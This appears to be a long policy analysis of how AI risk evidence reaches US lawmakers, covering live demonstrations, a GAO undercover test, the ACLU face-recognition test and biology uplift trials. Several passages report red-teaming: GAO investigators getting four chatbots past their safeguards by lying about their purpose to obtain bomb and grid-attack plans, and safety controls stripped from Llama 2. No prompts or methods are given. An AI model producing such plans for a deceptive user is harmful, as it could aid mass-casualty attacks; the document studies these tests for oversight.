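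A single demonstration could support all of these policies because a model that finds flaws helps whoever uses it. Anthropic had made a similar argument after the espionage campaign, when it defended releasing its models by saying that the abilities attackers misuse are also crucial for defense (quoted in Gizmodo's *Congress Calls Anthropic CEO to Testify About AI Cyberattack Allegedly From China*).

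To decide how widely to share a model like Mythos, members need to know whether defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. The answer probably varies by industry. A large bank can often patch its software within days. Garbarino pointed out that water utilities and power plants may have flaws that "might not be able to be fixed". Finding more of these flaws would help the owners only if they could protect the equipment another way, such as by disconnecting it from the internet.

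Several of the members who most needed to ask about this missed the briefing, including Ogles and the senior Democrats on the committee and his subcommittee, Bennie Thompson and Delia Ramirez. Ogles was planning a hearing related to Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. His subcommittee held a hearing on AI security on June 4. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists four witnesses, none of them from Anthropic, so members had no chance that day to question the people who had run the demonstration.

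### Choosing demonstrations for impact

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks and briefs people about them, used to show audiences a model solving a graduate-level mathematics problem. The demonstration made little impression because people couldn't follow the problem or the model's reasoning, and they concluded only that computers were good at computer tasks.

Palisade replaced the problem with a simple cipher. Participants first think for a minute or two about how they would crack it or, in a longer version, spend ten minutes trying. They then watch DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, reason in writing through hypotheses and solve the cipher, usually faster than they did. Palisade found that people then stopped objecting that AI can't really think or be creative, although many might still say so if asked.

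A mathematician would probably have learned more from the harder problem, but the cipher was better evidence for everyone else because their own attempt at it gave them a baseline. Palisade chose the cipher for its impact, which in this case came from people understanding what they saw.

A demonstration's impact on legislators is a much worse guide to a model's danger when the subject is shocking in itself. A plan to bomb the Capitol would horrify a member of Congress whether or not it would work. If a useless plan is as horrifying as a competent one, the member's reaction is no evidence either way about whether the model would help a terrorist.

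Presenters can drift toward shocking examples without meaning to mislead anyone. CivAI has given more than 100 briefings, and any group with that much practice learns which examples hold an audience's attention. Suppose a group has ten genuine demonstrations, one of a serious risk and nine of minor risks, and each is equally likely to be the most shocking. If the group always shows the most shocking one, it has a one in ten chance of showing the serious risk, but it will alarm the audience either way.

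Demonstrations also affect people more when they are personal. Michael Moore, the security chief for Arizona's secretary of state, used CivAI's tool to train election officials. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," Moore told Pluribus News. Lowenthal is more likely to remember a clone of his own voice than a clone of a stranger's, though it is hardly better evidence about fraud.

CivAI calls its evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". Pedro Allende, a Homeland Security under secretary, made a similar case at NCITE's September session, where he called typing in a planned attack and seeing the response "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". Both are right that an answer is hard to deny when you have just gotten it from a model yourself, but most legislators can't judge whether an answer about explosives or viruses is correct.

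Presenters could fix much of this with little extra work. They could have someone spend the same amount of time answering the questions with a search engine, then give both sets of answers to an expert without revealing which came from the model. Members could still type their own questions, and they would learn whether the model had added anything beyond what a search provides.

### What Congress did next

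Members told Axios that the April session gave them new urgency about regulating AI. The clearest result so far is the second session in September.

LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) shows that the House passed a bill in November 2025 requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorists might use generative AI. This was five months before the April session, so the session did not prompt the bill. Its sponsor, August Pfluger, called what he saw at the session "very scary", but he had clearly been worried beforehand. Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a Senate version on June 11, 2026, seven weeks after the session, according to the U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), but nothing public links the two events.

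Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus in November 2026. According to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, the announcement pointed to real breaches, one at Hugging Face in July and others involving Anthropic's models.

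## Undercover and outside tests delivered as findings

The members who typed attack plans into NCITE's laptops could not tell whether the answers would have worked. In spring 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, tried to find out. Its investigators got attack plans from four popular AI platforms without telling the companies, then took the plans to experts and visited places the platforms had suggested. Lawmakers did not watch any of this, but received a 61-page report, which the GAO released on November 18.

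### Four platforms and two attacks

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked the GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy. The GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators identified the four most-used platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) and randomly assigned each to a scenario. The GAO labeled them A to D in the results, so readers can't tell which company's product did what.

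Random assignment stopped the investigators from giving each platform the scenario it was likely to handle worst. But the test doesn't allow a fair comparison of the companies, because each platform faced only one scenario and was tested on it only once.

In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's analysis of the report, Brinsa (2026) writes that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prompts from published research, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised and got around the safeguards with techniques that the GAO calls common but does not publish. They had planned to end each test when the platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it gave none. All four platforms produced plans in under 12 hours.

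The time limit makes this result easier to interpret than a live demonstration because readers know roughly how much effort a success took. But the result is based on only four tests. If the platforms were interchangeable, four successes out of four would rule out a true success rate below about 47 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), published the previous December, had already concluded that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, so it was no surprise that the investigators got past the safeguards. The new report added a check on whether the resulting plans were any good.

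### How investigators checked the plans

Two platforms suggested putting a bomb in a vehicle, and each named a venue, a date and a time. The other two suggested attacking specific electrical substations, one with a drone and one with firearms.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that the GAO took the bomb plans to the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. According to Brinsa, the GAO consulted a director at an association of electric companies about the grid plans. Investigators also visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and looked into whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities.

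*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reported that one plan put roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have made the targets in another hard to see. An attacker could discover these mistakes the same way the investigators did, by going to look, so they matter much less than a mistake in the instructions for a bomb would. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's technology audits, said experts had confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). But the experts were judging written instructions. Nobody built a device, and the GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step.

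The word "viable" in the report's title has a fairly narrow meaning. Brinsa notes that the GAO used it for plans that a person "would likely be able to carry out" with the information provided. The attack's success would still depend on things like traffic, weather and the police.

Even so, an expert's judgment that a plan is workable is far more than Congress seems to have got at the April session.

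### Hours rather than weeks or months

The most important claim for a lawmaker is about speed. GAO wrote in the web summary of *Artificial Intelligence* that the information "wasn't new" but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". If the claim is right, the models' contribution was to save an attacker time.

The investigators measured the hours, but the summary doesn't explain where the weeks and months come from. It describes prompts, research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but not a second team that attempted the same plans with a search engine and the same 24-hour limit. The comparison may rest on the experts' sense of how long such planning usually takes, which would be a reasonable rough guide rather than a measured baseline. The GAO also cautions that even the 12-hour figure could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

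How much an attacker could do without AI probably differs a lot between the two scenarios. People have already attacked substations with guns, apparently without any help from AI. Gunmen did so in California in 2013, and in December 2022 a shooting in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers. A platform that suggests the same kind of attack saves its user little more than the work of finding a target on a map. Building a large bomb takes more technical knowledge, so an AI system that keeps answering questions could make more of a difference.

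Planning is also only part of an attack. The men behind the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing spent more than six months acquiring materials and preparing, and a chatbot could not have collected the materials for them. But saving time on research could still be dangerous. An angry person who would give up after three weeks of reading may carry on if the research takes an afternoon, and a shorter plot gives friends and police less time to notice it.

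A controlled trial could measure uplift, which the experts guessed at. The GAO already has the scenarios, the time limit and people qualified to grade the plans.

### What the companies replied

All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring. Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it works to improve safety with each release. These replies are plausible, but they come from companies that want to avoid regulation. The GAO could check them by rerunning the tests on the current models.

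Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. Mascaro reported that the company told the GAO it could not verify the findings. It also objected to the comparison between models. The GAO had shared findings with companies that asked.

OpenAI gave the most specific reply. According to Brinsa, it reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy, meaning more than 99 percent complied. ChatGPT still failed by the GAO's measure, because the investigators came away with a plan.

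The two measures conflict because OpenAI counted single answers, while the GAO judged the whole attempt. If the three answers that OpenAI faulted contained the crucial details, fixing those would have protected the public. But if the investigators assembled most of the plan from answers that OpenAI still considers acceptable, stricter refusals would help only if they also blocked many innocent questions. Outsiders can't tell which is true without the transcripts, so this would be a good question for a closed hearing.

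Walsh described a similar exchange with a company he did not name. Its representatives had sorted more than 300 of the GAO's prompts and found that about a third drew benign answers, a third drew refusals, and a third drew attempts to redirect the user to safer ground. Walsh thought the company was almost "showing off" its safeguards with these figures, but pointed out that the investigators had still got what they were after.

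One company's monitoring led it to suspend the undercover account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, though the GAO couldn't tell whether they did so deliberately. A real attacker could have saved the plan by then. But a suspension might also lead a company to report a real attacker to the police, and a test that ends when the plan is finished can't measure how often that would stop an attack.

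### A promise of hearings

Hassan responded on the day of the release, saying one of her first hearings as chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee would be about AI risks and ways to improve safety. She is due to become chair in January 2027, when the Democrats take control.

In her statement, Hassan said that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that without action by Congress it was "a question of when — not if" somebody would use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. The first claim has decent support from the GAO's tests and from incidents reported by ABC News. Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried, unsuccessfully, to build missiles with its model's help. The second claim is a forecast of what people will do, which no test of a model can support. The GAO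 also did not test whether any particular law would help.

The GAO left that question open by closing with observations rather than recommendations. It usually reviews government programs and can tell the responsible agency what to fix. Walsh acknowledged that this study was somewhat of a departure. No federal agency was running the four platforms, so a hearing will have to work out who should act. In most of the GAO's older undercover tests, that was obvious.

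### Fake companies and bomb parts

In December 2005, two teams of GAO investigators each drove a small amount of radioactive material across the US border, one from Canada and one from Mexico. The radiation detectors set off alarms. The investigators showed border officers forged licenses, based on documents found on the internet, and the officers let them through. As with the AI platforms, the safeguard detected the problem, but the testers got past it with a false explanation.

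The GAO next tested how easily a criminal could get a genuine license. In 2007 its investigators invented a company, rented a mailbox and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC issued a license within 28 days without visiting the company or meeting its staff. The investigators then altered copies of the license to remove the limit on quantity and arranged to buy dozens of industrial gauges. Together, the gauges would have contained enough radioactive material for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter it.

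The investigators also applied in Maryland, where the state issues such licenses. Officials there said they would inspect the company's premises first, and the investigators withdrew the application. The comparison made the finding unusually helpful because it pointed to the check the NRC was missing.

The NRC suspended its licensing program as soon as the GAO told it about the fake company. Within two weeks it issued guidance calling for closer screening of new applicants, including site visits or meetings in some cases. A Senate subcommittee held its public hearing on the test a month later, in July 2007.

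The fixes helped but left gaps, which the GAO found only because it kept testing. In 2016 it reported that it had tried again with three fake companies, this time renting actual premises. Two applications failed and one succeeded. In 2022 it reported using forged licenses to buy radioactive material from two vendors.

Airport screening proved harder to fix. In 2007, GAO investigators hid bomb components in their luggage and on their bodies and carried them through checkpoints at 19 US airports. The components cost less than $150. The GAO had also set off such devices in tests, including at a national laboratory, and concluded that they could severely damage an airliner. It therefore had physical evidence of the potential harm, whereas its AI report relies on expert opinion for this.

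By 2015, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was already training airport screeners to spot bomb parts and testing them with its own undercover staff. It stressed that the checkpoint was only one of many layers of security. That year, leaked results showed that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had gotten mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The department reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered new training for every screener. The TSA also set up a process that year for fixing weaknesses found in tests, but it had not yet resolved any of them when the GAO later reviewed it, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*.

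The difference seems to be mainly in the remedy. The NRC could require a visit to a new company, which takes a few hours and happens once. The TSA needs tens of thousands of people to notice a rare object among millions of ordinary bags, day after day. AI safeguards look more like the TSA's problem, because they have to detect a few malicious users among very many curious ones. But AI companies can change a model's behavior everywhere at once, while the TSA has to retrain its staff.

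The GAO set out to test defenses, and its undercover tests correctly identified weak ones. The tests would have been a poor forecast of attacks. No one has used a dirty bomb in the United States, and no bomb has brought down a US airliner since the 2007 tests, although a man who boarded in Amsterdam tried to blow up a flight over Detroit in December 2009.

### The college investigation that needed correcting

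An audit can also go wrong in ways its audience cannot see. In August 2010, Gregory Kutz, who led the GAO's special investigations, testified to the Senate's education committee about for-profit colleges. Undercover applicants had visited 15 of them. Staff at four had encouraged the applicants to commit fraud, for example by hiding savings on applications for federal aid. Kutz testified that staff at all 15 had made deceptive or otherwise questionable statements. Senators watched hidden-camera footage of some encounters, and shares in for-profit college companies fell.

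That November the GAO issued a revised version. Critics counted changes to 16 of the 28 findings, nearly all of which made the colleges look less bad, often by adding context to what an employee had said. The GAO said its overall message still stood, and the hidden-camera footage did show some serious misconduct. The GAO later reorganized the unit that had done the work.

The direction of the corrections is more worrying than their number. Honest note-taking mistakes should sometimes favor the colleges and sometimes hurt them. If each of 16 corrections were equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least 14 would favor the colleges would be about 1 in 500. The investigators need not have been dishonest. People who go looking for deception tend to remember the most deceptive part of a conversation, and a summary written for a hearing leaves out the dull parts.

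The revision came almost four months after the hearing, and by then senators had already cited the original findings in public. The colleges' supporters then used the errors to attack the whole investigation, including the parts that were sound.

Recordings made it possible to correct the 2010 report. The AI report will be harder to correct because the GAO has withheld its prompts and the most dangerous answers. Publishing instructions for a bomb would be reckless, but secrecy keeps the public from catching the kind of mistake the GAO made with the colleges. Before Hassan's hearing, the GAO could reduce this problem by showing the complete conversations to government scientists who have security clearances and took no part in the original test.

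### Members of Congress matched to mugshots

Campaigners run tests of this kind too. On July 26, 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a test of Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was selling to police departments. The ACLU wanted Congress to halt police use of the technology. It had paid $12.33 to compare official photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 publicly available arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members, including the civil rights leader John Lewis, with people who had been arrested.

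The software misidentified 28 of the 535 members of Congress, or about 5 percent. But it had compared each member with all 25,000 arrest photos, for a total of about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members matched a single photo, only one comparison in about 478,000 was wrong.

Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions. An engineer comparing two products may care about errors per comparison. A person whose face the police run through a database cares about the chance of at least one false match, and this grows with the size of the database. At the ACLU's error rate, and assuming that errors are independent, the chances are roughly as follows:

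| Photos in the database | Chance that an innocent person gets a false match |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 25,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 19% |
| 500,000 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 88% |

The ACLU's headline understated the problem in one respect. Many police databases hold millions of photos, and at that size an error rate that sounds negligible could produce false matches for most of the innocent people searched.

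The test also gave the software no chance to make a correct match, because the ACLU searched for members of Congress in a collection of other people's arrest photos. The ACLU therefore counted every match as an error. The test doesn't measure how often Rekognition would find a suspect who really was in the database, which the police would want to weigh against the false alarms.

The ACLU also found that people of color made up about 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches. About 10 percent of the members of color were falsely matched, compared with about 4 percent of the white members. If the errors were random, a gap this large would appear about 1 percent of the time. The software may have been worse at telling darker faces apart, as other researchers had found with similar products. Or the arrest photos may have included a disproportionate number of Black people,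 which would give Black members more potential lookalikes. The ACLU's result can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would worry a Black resident of a city whose police used the service.

### The dispute over the threshold

Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold that the user can change. The ACLU had left the threshold at the default, 80 percent. That number is a cutoff on the software's own scale, not the probability that a match is right, and lowering it produces more right matches and more wrong ones.

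Amazon objected that an 80 percent threshold was suitable for jobs like sorting celebrity photos, and that police should use 99 percent. It ran a similar test at 99 percent, comparing members of Congress with more than 850,000 faces, and reported no false matches. At the ACLU's error rate, a test that size would have produced about 950.

However, Amazon used different photos and didn't publish them, so nobody else could repeat its test. A stricter threshold also makes the software miss more of the people police are looking for, and officers who keep getting no result have a reason to lower the threshold.

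The ACLU replied that Amazon shipped the product with the threshold at 80 percent and did nothing to stop police from leaving it there. Later evidence supported the ACLU on this. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which Amazon had presented as a model customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it didn't use a threshold at all. Its officers looked at the few closest matches, however low their scores.

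Careful users could get the results Amazon described, but police might not be careful, as the ACLU argued. A legislator deciding whether to ban the technology should consider both points. If the software fails only at the wrong setting, a law could require the right one, which would restrict the police much less than a ban.

### What lawmakers did about face recognition

On the day the ACLU published its results, Lewis and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom the software had also misidentified, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to ask for a meeting. Other members also sent letters. The House Oversight Committee held hearings on face recognition in 2019 and 2020, where members of both parties sounded alarmed, but Congress passed no law restricting police use. Amazon stopped selling the service to police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd.

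Other companies' face-recognition software did cause real harm. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he had not committed, after a search of tens of millions of photos wrongly matched his driver's license photo with a blurry image of a shoplifter.

In August 2019, the ACLU repeated its test on California's state legislators. Rekognition wrongly matched 26 of the 120 with arrest photos, again from a collection of 25,000. The error rate was about one in 115,000 comparisons, four times the rate in the test on Congress. Amazon again complained about the settings. One of the 26 was Phil Ting, an assembly member from San Francisco who had written a bill to ban face recognition in police body cameras.

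The bill became law that October, but it had already advanced before the test. Ting had introduced it in February and the Assembly had passed it in May, three months before the ACLU ran the software on anyone in Sacramento. San Francisco had also banned its own agencies from using face recognition that May. The test may have helped in the state senate, where the bill still needed votes. It probably also helped that the bill would take little away from police, since Axon, the largest maker of body cameras, had announced in June that it would not put face matching in its products for the time being.

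The senate also shortened the ban to three years. It expired at the start of 2023, after a bill to make it permanent failed.

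## Capability evaluations and controlled trials in the hearing record

In September 2023, more than two-thirds of US senators attended a closed forum on AI with over 20 executives, campaigners and researchers. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told the forum that his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download. He said the model had then given them instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet, according to the Press Herald.

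Harris and Zuckerberg may both have been right. Harris had good evidence that Llama 2's safeguards were cheap to remove, and Zuckerberg doesn't seem to have disputed it. Zuckerberg's reply raised the question of how much the model adds to what people can already find with a search engine or in a library. Two senators who were there recalled Harris answering that the model gave more detailed guidance than anything online. But neither man offered a comparison, so on this point the senators could rely only on the two men's claims.

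Individual senators had no chance to question either of them during the morning session, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer moderated. Accounts of the reaction differ. One senator remembered the exchange as a rare moment that caught the room's attention before the next speaker took over, while Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* reports that people burst out laughing. The forum was not a hearing, so there is no published transcript to check.

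Researchers have since studied the question with written tests, planning exercises and laboratory trials. So far, AI has helped less the closer a study has come to physical work.

### Outscoring virologists

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Most of the difficulty comes from the format, in which test takers must pick out every true statement from a list. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. The model did better than 94 percent of the experts (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

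The result is impressive, but the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. The experts also worked under unusual conditions, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no option to ask a colleague.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar test with more than 280 open-ended biology questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 percent. Models outscored them in 2024 and by 2025 scored up to 60 percent higher than they had, or roughly 61 percent.

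These tests are good evidence of what models know but weaker evidence of what a beginner could do with one, because a beginner has to think of the right question and notice when the answer is wrong. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, made a similar point about medicine at the 2023 forum, telling senators that doing well on the medical school entrance exam did not make GPT-4 suitable for medical use.

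### Planning with and without a model

Planning exercises include the baseline directly by giving one group a model and the internet, and another group only the internet. RAND, a think tank, published an early example in January 2024. Small teams played attackers and planned a biological attack, and experts graded the plans. Plans from the teams with models were not significantly more viable. Supporters of Zuckerberg's view could fairly cite this result at the time, but RAND compared only about a dozen teams, and the models were from 2023.

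Later studies found large effects. In the UK institute's exercise on virus protocols, the odds rose 4.7-fold, and even the low end of the confidence interval (2.8 to 7.9) is a big improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, either with models or with only the internet. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). This is probably a ratio of odds rather than of raw scores, since the biggest gain on any single test was about fourfold.

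The novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The result is somewhat less reliable because the sample was small, everyone knew whether they had a model, and a few people found some of the published questions online. Even so, only a large error could account for all of a fourfold effect.

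Models working alone often outscored novices who were using them, which is the most useful finding for interpreting other tests. The novices may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A committee that hears only the model's own score will therefore tend to overestimate what a novice can do with the model.

### Novices in a laboratory

The 153-person laboratory trial, the largest of its kind, took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned people with almost no laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They practiced the general skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The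 models ran without some of their usual safety filters, which made the trial a better test of what they could do.

Just four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which gives some support to Zuckerberg's point about the internet.

The trial was too small to settle the matter, though. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed. Because so few participants succeeded, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Suppose a member of Congress initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely. After learning only that the trial found no significant difference, the member should still put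 the chance of a doubling at about 40 percent.

Other results from the same trial look better for AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and its members who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Lobbyists on either side could mislead a legislator by quoting the paper accurately but selectively.

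The trial also shows why test scores may not carry over to lab work. Models often gave the novices wrong DNA sequences and the wrong materials for one of the tasks, errors a novice would struggle to notice. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. More practice with AI might have helped them, though the people who used the models most did no better.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. AI companies would probably welcome a null result. But the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people grading the samples did not know who had used AI, so it would have been hard to bias the outcome.

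Before the trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would succeed. They overestimated both groups and expected a benefit from AI that did not appear. Their errors are a reason for caution about the GAO's comparison of hours with "weeks or months" if that comparison rests on experts' impressions.

| Study | Who did the work | Compared with | Result (95% range) |
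|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | A model alone | Expert virologists | Beat 94% of them |
| UK AI Security Institute, protocol writing | Nonexperts with models | Nonexperts with the internet | 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, with or without models | Novices with the internet | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 77 novices with models | 76 novices with the internet | 0.79 times the success rate (0.24 to 2.62) |

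None of these studies tested a whole attack. Participants in the laboratory trial received the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to get without attracting attention. The models have improved since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### What the December 2025 hearing heard

In November 2023, Senate testimony in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* asked Congress to require developers of risky models to red-team and evaluate them, and to have an agency audit the models. Developers could still choose whether to report their results to the federal government when a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology on December 17, 2025.

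Jassi Pannu, a physician at the same center, pointed this out. In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu (2025) also gave members a careful survey of test scores. Pannu wrote that the virology test assessed knowledge, and that "some LLMs now outperform expert virologists" on it. The survey also included less alarming results, such as models' failure to match human experts on a broad academic exam. On weapons, Pannu wrote only that some of the information models provide "could potentially enable" an attack.

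The statement defined uplift but cited no trial that had measured it in people. A member could learn from it that models contain a great deal of virology knowledge, but not how much that knowledge would help a beginner. Timing partly explains the omission, since the UK institute's report came out that same month and the studies by Zhang, Hong and their colleagues followed in February.

Members do not seem to have asked about the gap. The majority selected the excerpts in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, which show questions from three members. Dan Crenshaw asked how AI could help identify biological threats, Russ Fulcher asked which parts of a presidential order on biological research would stop them, and Diana Harshbarger asked about early warning signs of misuse. Matthew McKnight, who ran the biosecurity business of the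 biotechnology company Ginkgo, answered Harshbarger by describing its monitoring tools. *Congressional Witnesses*, an online database, lists James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience and Fiona Havers, formerly of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, alongside Pannu and McKnight, so Diggans and Havers probably testified too.

The senior Democrats mostly talked about other subjects. Yvette Clarke, who had worked on the power grid and deepfakes in earlier Congresses, mentioned "a virus created by Artificial Intelligence" in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Clarke, 2025), but only to argue that the administration had left the country unprepared for any pandemic. Pallone (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, discussed health insurance, on which the House was due to vote that afternoon.

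Nobody in these statements and excerpts claimed that a model able to beat virologists on a test could make a weapon. The test results were overlooked more than they were exaggerated. Senators had been bolder with forecasts. At a 2023 hearing, one recalled that witnesses, including Dario Amodei, had put severe biological dangers about two years away, then added that "it may be shorter", according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*.

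Exaggeration was easier to find in the press. TIME reported in a headline that AI had outsmarted virus experts "in the lab", although the virology test consisted of written questions. The advocacy group ARI (2026) then cited that article in a two-page lobbying brief on DNA synthesis, though it also cited a research paper on how to turn capability tests into estimates of risk.

### A letter and a bill about DNA

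In June 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA. Many biologists and former security officials signed too. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls for requiring sellers to check every order for dangerous sequences, verify that the customer is legitimate and keep records. Makers of DNA-synthesis machines would have to screen as well.

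The letter handles the evidence well. It says that AI systems outperform virologists "on questions" about laboratory procedures, and it calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". It claims only a "real possibility" that AI will meaningfully erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons.

The headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) dropped this caution. According to the headline, the executives warned that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons", but that claim does not appear in the letter. A busy member of Congress is more likely to see the headline than the letter's third paragraph.

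AI companies have a reason to like this proposal, since most of the work would fall on DNA sellers. But several DNA companies also signed. Many already screen their orders, and Pannu had told the subcommittee that a federal rule would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researcher who had found little sign that deepfakes changed elections, also signed.

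Tristan Harris and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both signed the letter, which says that the case for DNA screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. They could agree on this without settling their argument from 2023, because an attacker who needs synthetic DNA has to get it from somewhere, whether the instructions came from Llama 2 or from YouTube. Uplift matters much more for a rule that would restrict the models themselves, because such a rule prevents little harm if people can do just as well without them.

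Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on January 29, more than four months before the letter. The bill would require DNA sellers to screen both orders and customers, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, trace the idea partly to a recommendation from a national commission on biotechnology; it did not come from a test of an AI model.

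The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. In June, that was still the latest action listed by the unofficial tracker wtfvote.us (*Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026), and there is no sign that the bill has moved since. A House Science subcommittee scheduled a hearing on biotechnology and national security for September 16, according to Legis1. If the bill does not pass by early January 2027, it will lapse with the current Congress.

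The White House acted first, releasing a policy on November 5 that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding, and a later president could withdraw it. The report lists writing the policy into law as one option for Congress.

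The Congressional Research Service wrote this brief to inform members, and updated it on November 16. It explains uplift and cautions that biological designs from AI may not work. It also reports Anthropic's disclosure that some users had bypassed its biological safeguards, and notes that they were working scientists whom the company did not accuse of intending harm. But it cites neither the virology test nor any of the trials, although the two largest had been public for nine months. Members would have learned more about uplift from two sentences on the results of the written tasks and the laboratory trial than from anything in the published excerpts from the December hearing.

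### Hacking scores and the British institute

Hacking tests require less inference than tests that only ask a model questions about biological viruses. A model that breaks into a simulated network has done most of what it would do to a real one. Scoring is also simple, because the model either gets in or doesn't.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested AI models for dangerous capabilities since 2023. According to its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models completed about half of the tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. The length of task that a model could complete in half of its attempts was doubling roughly every eight months and had passed an hour by mid-2025.

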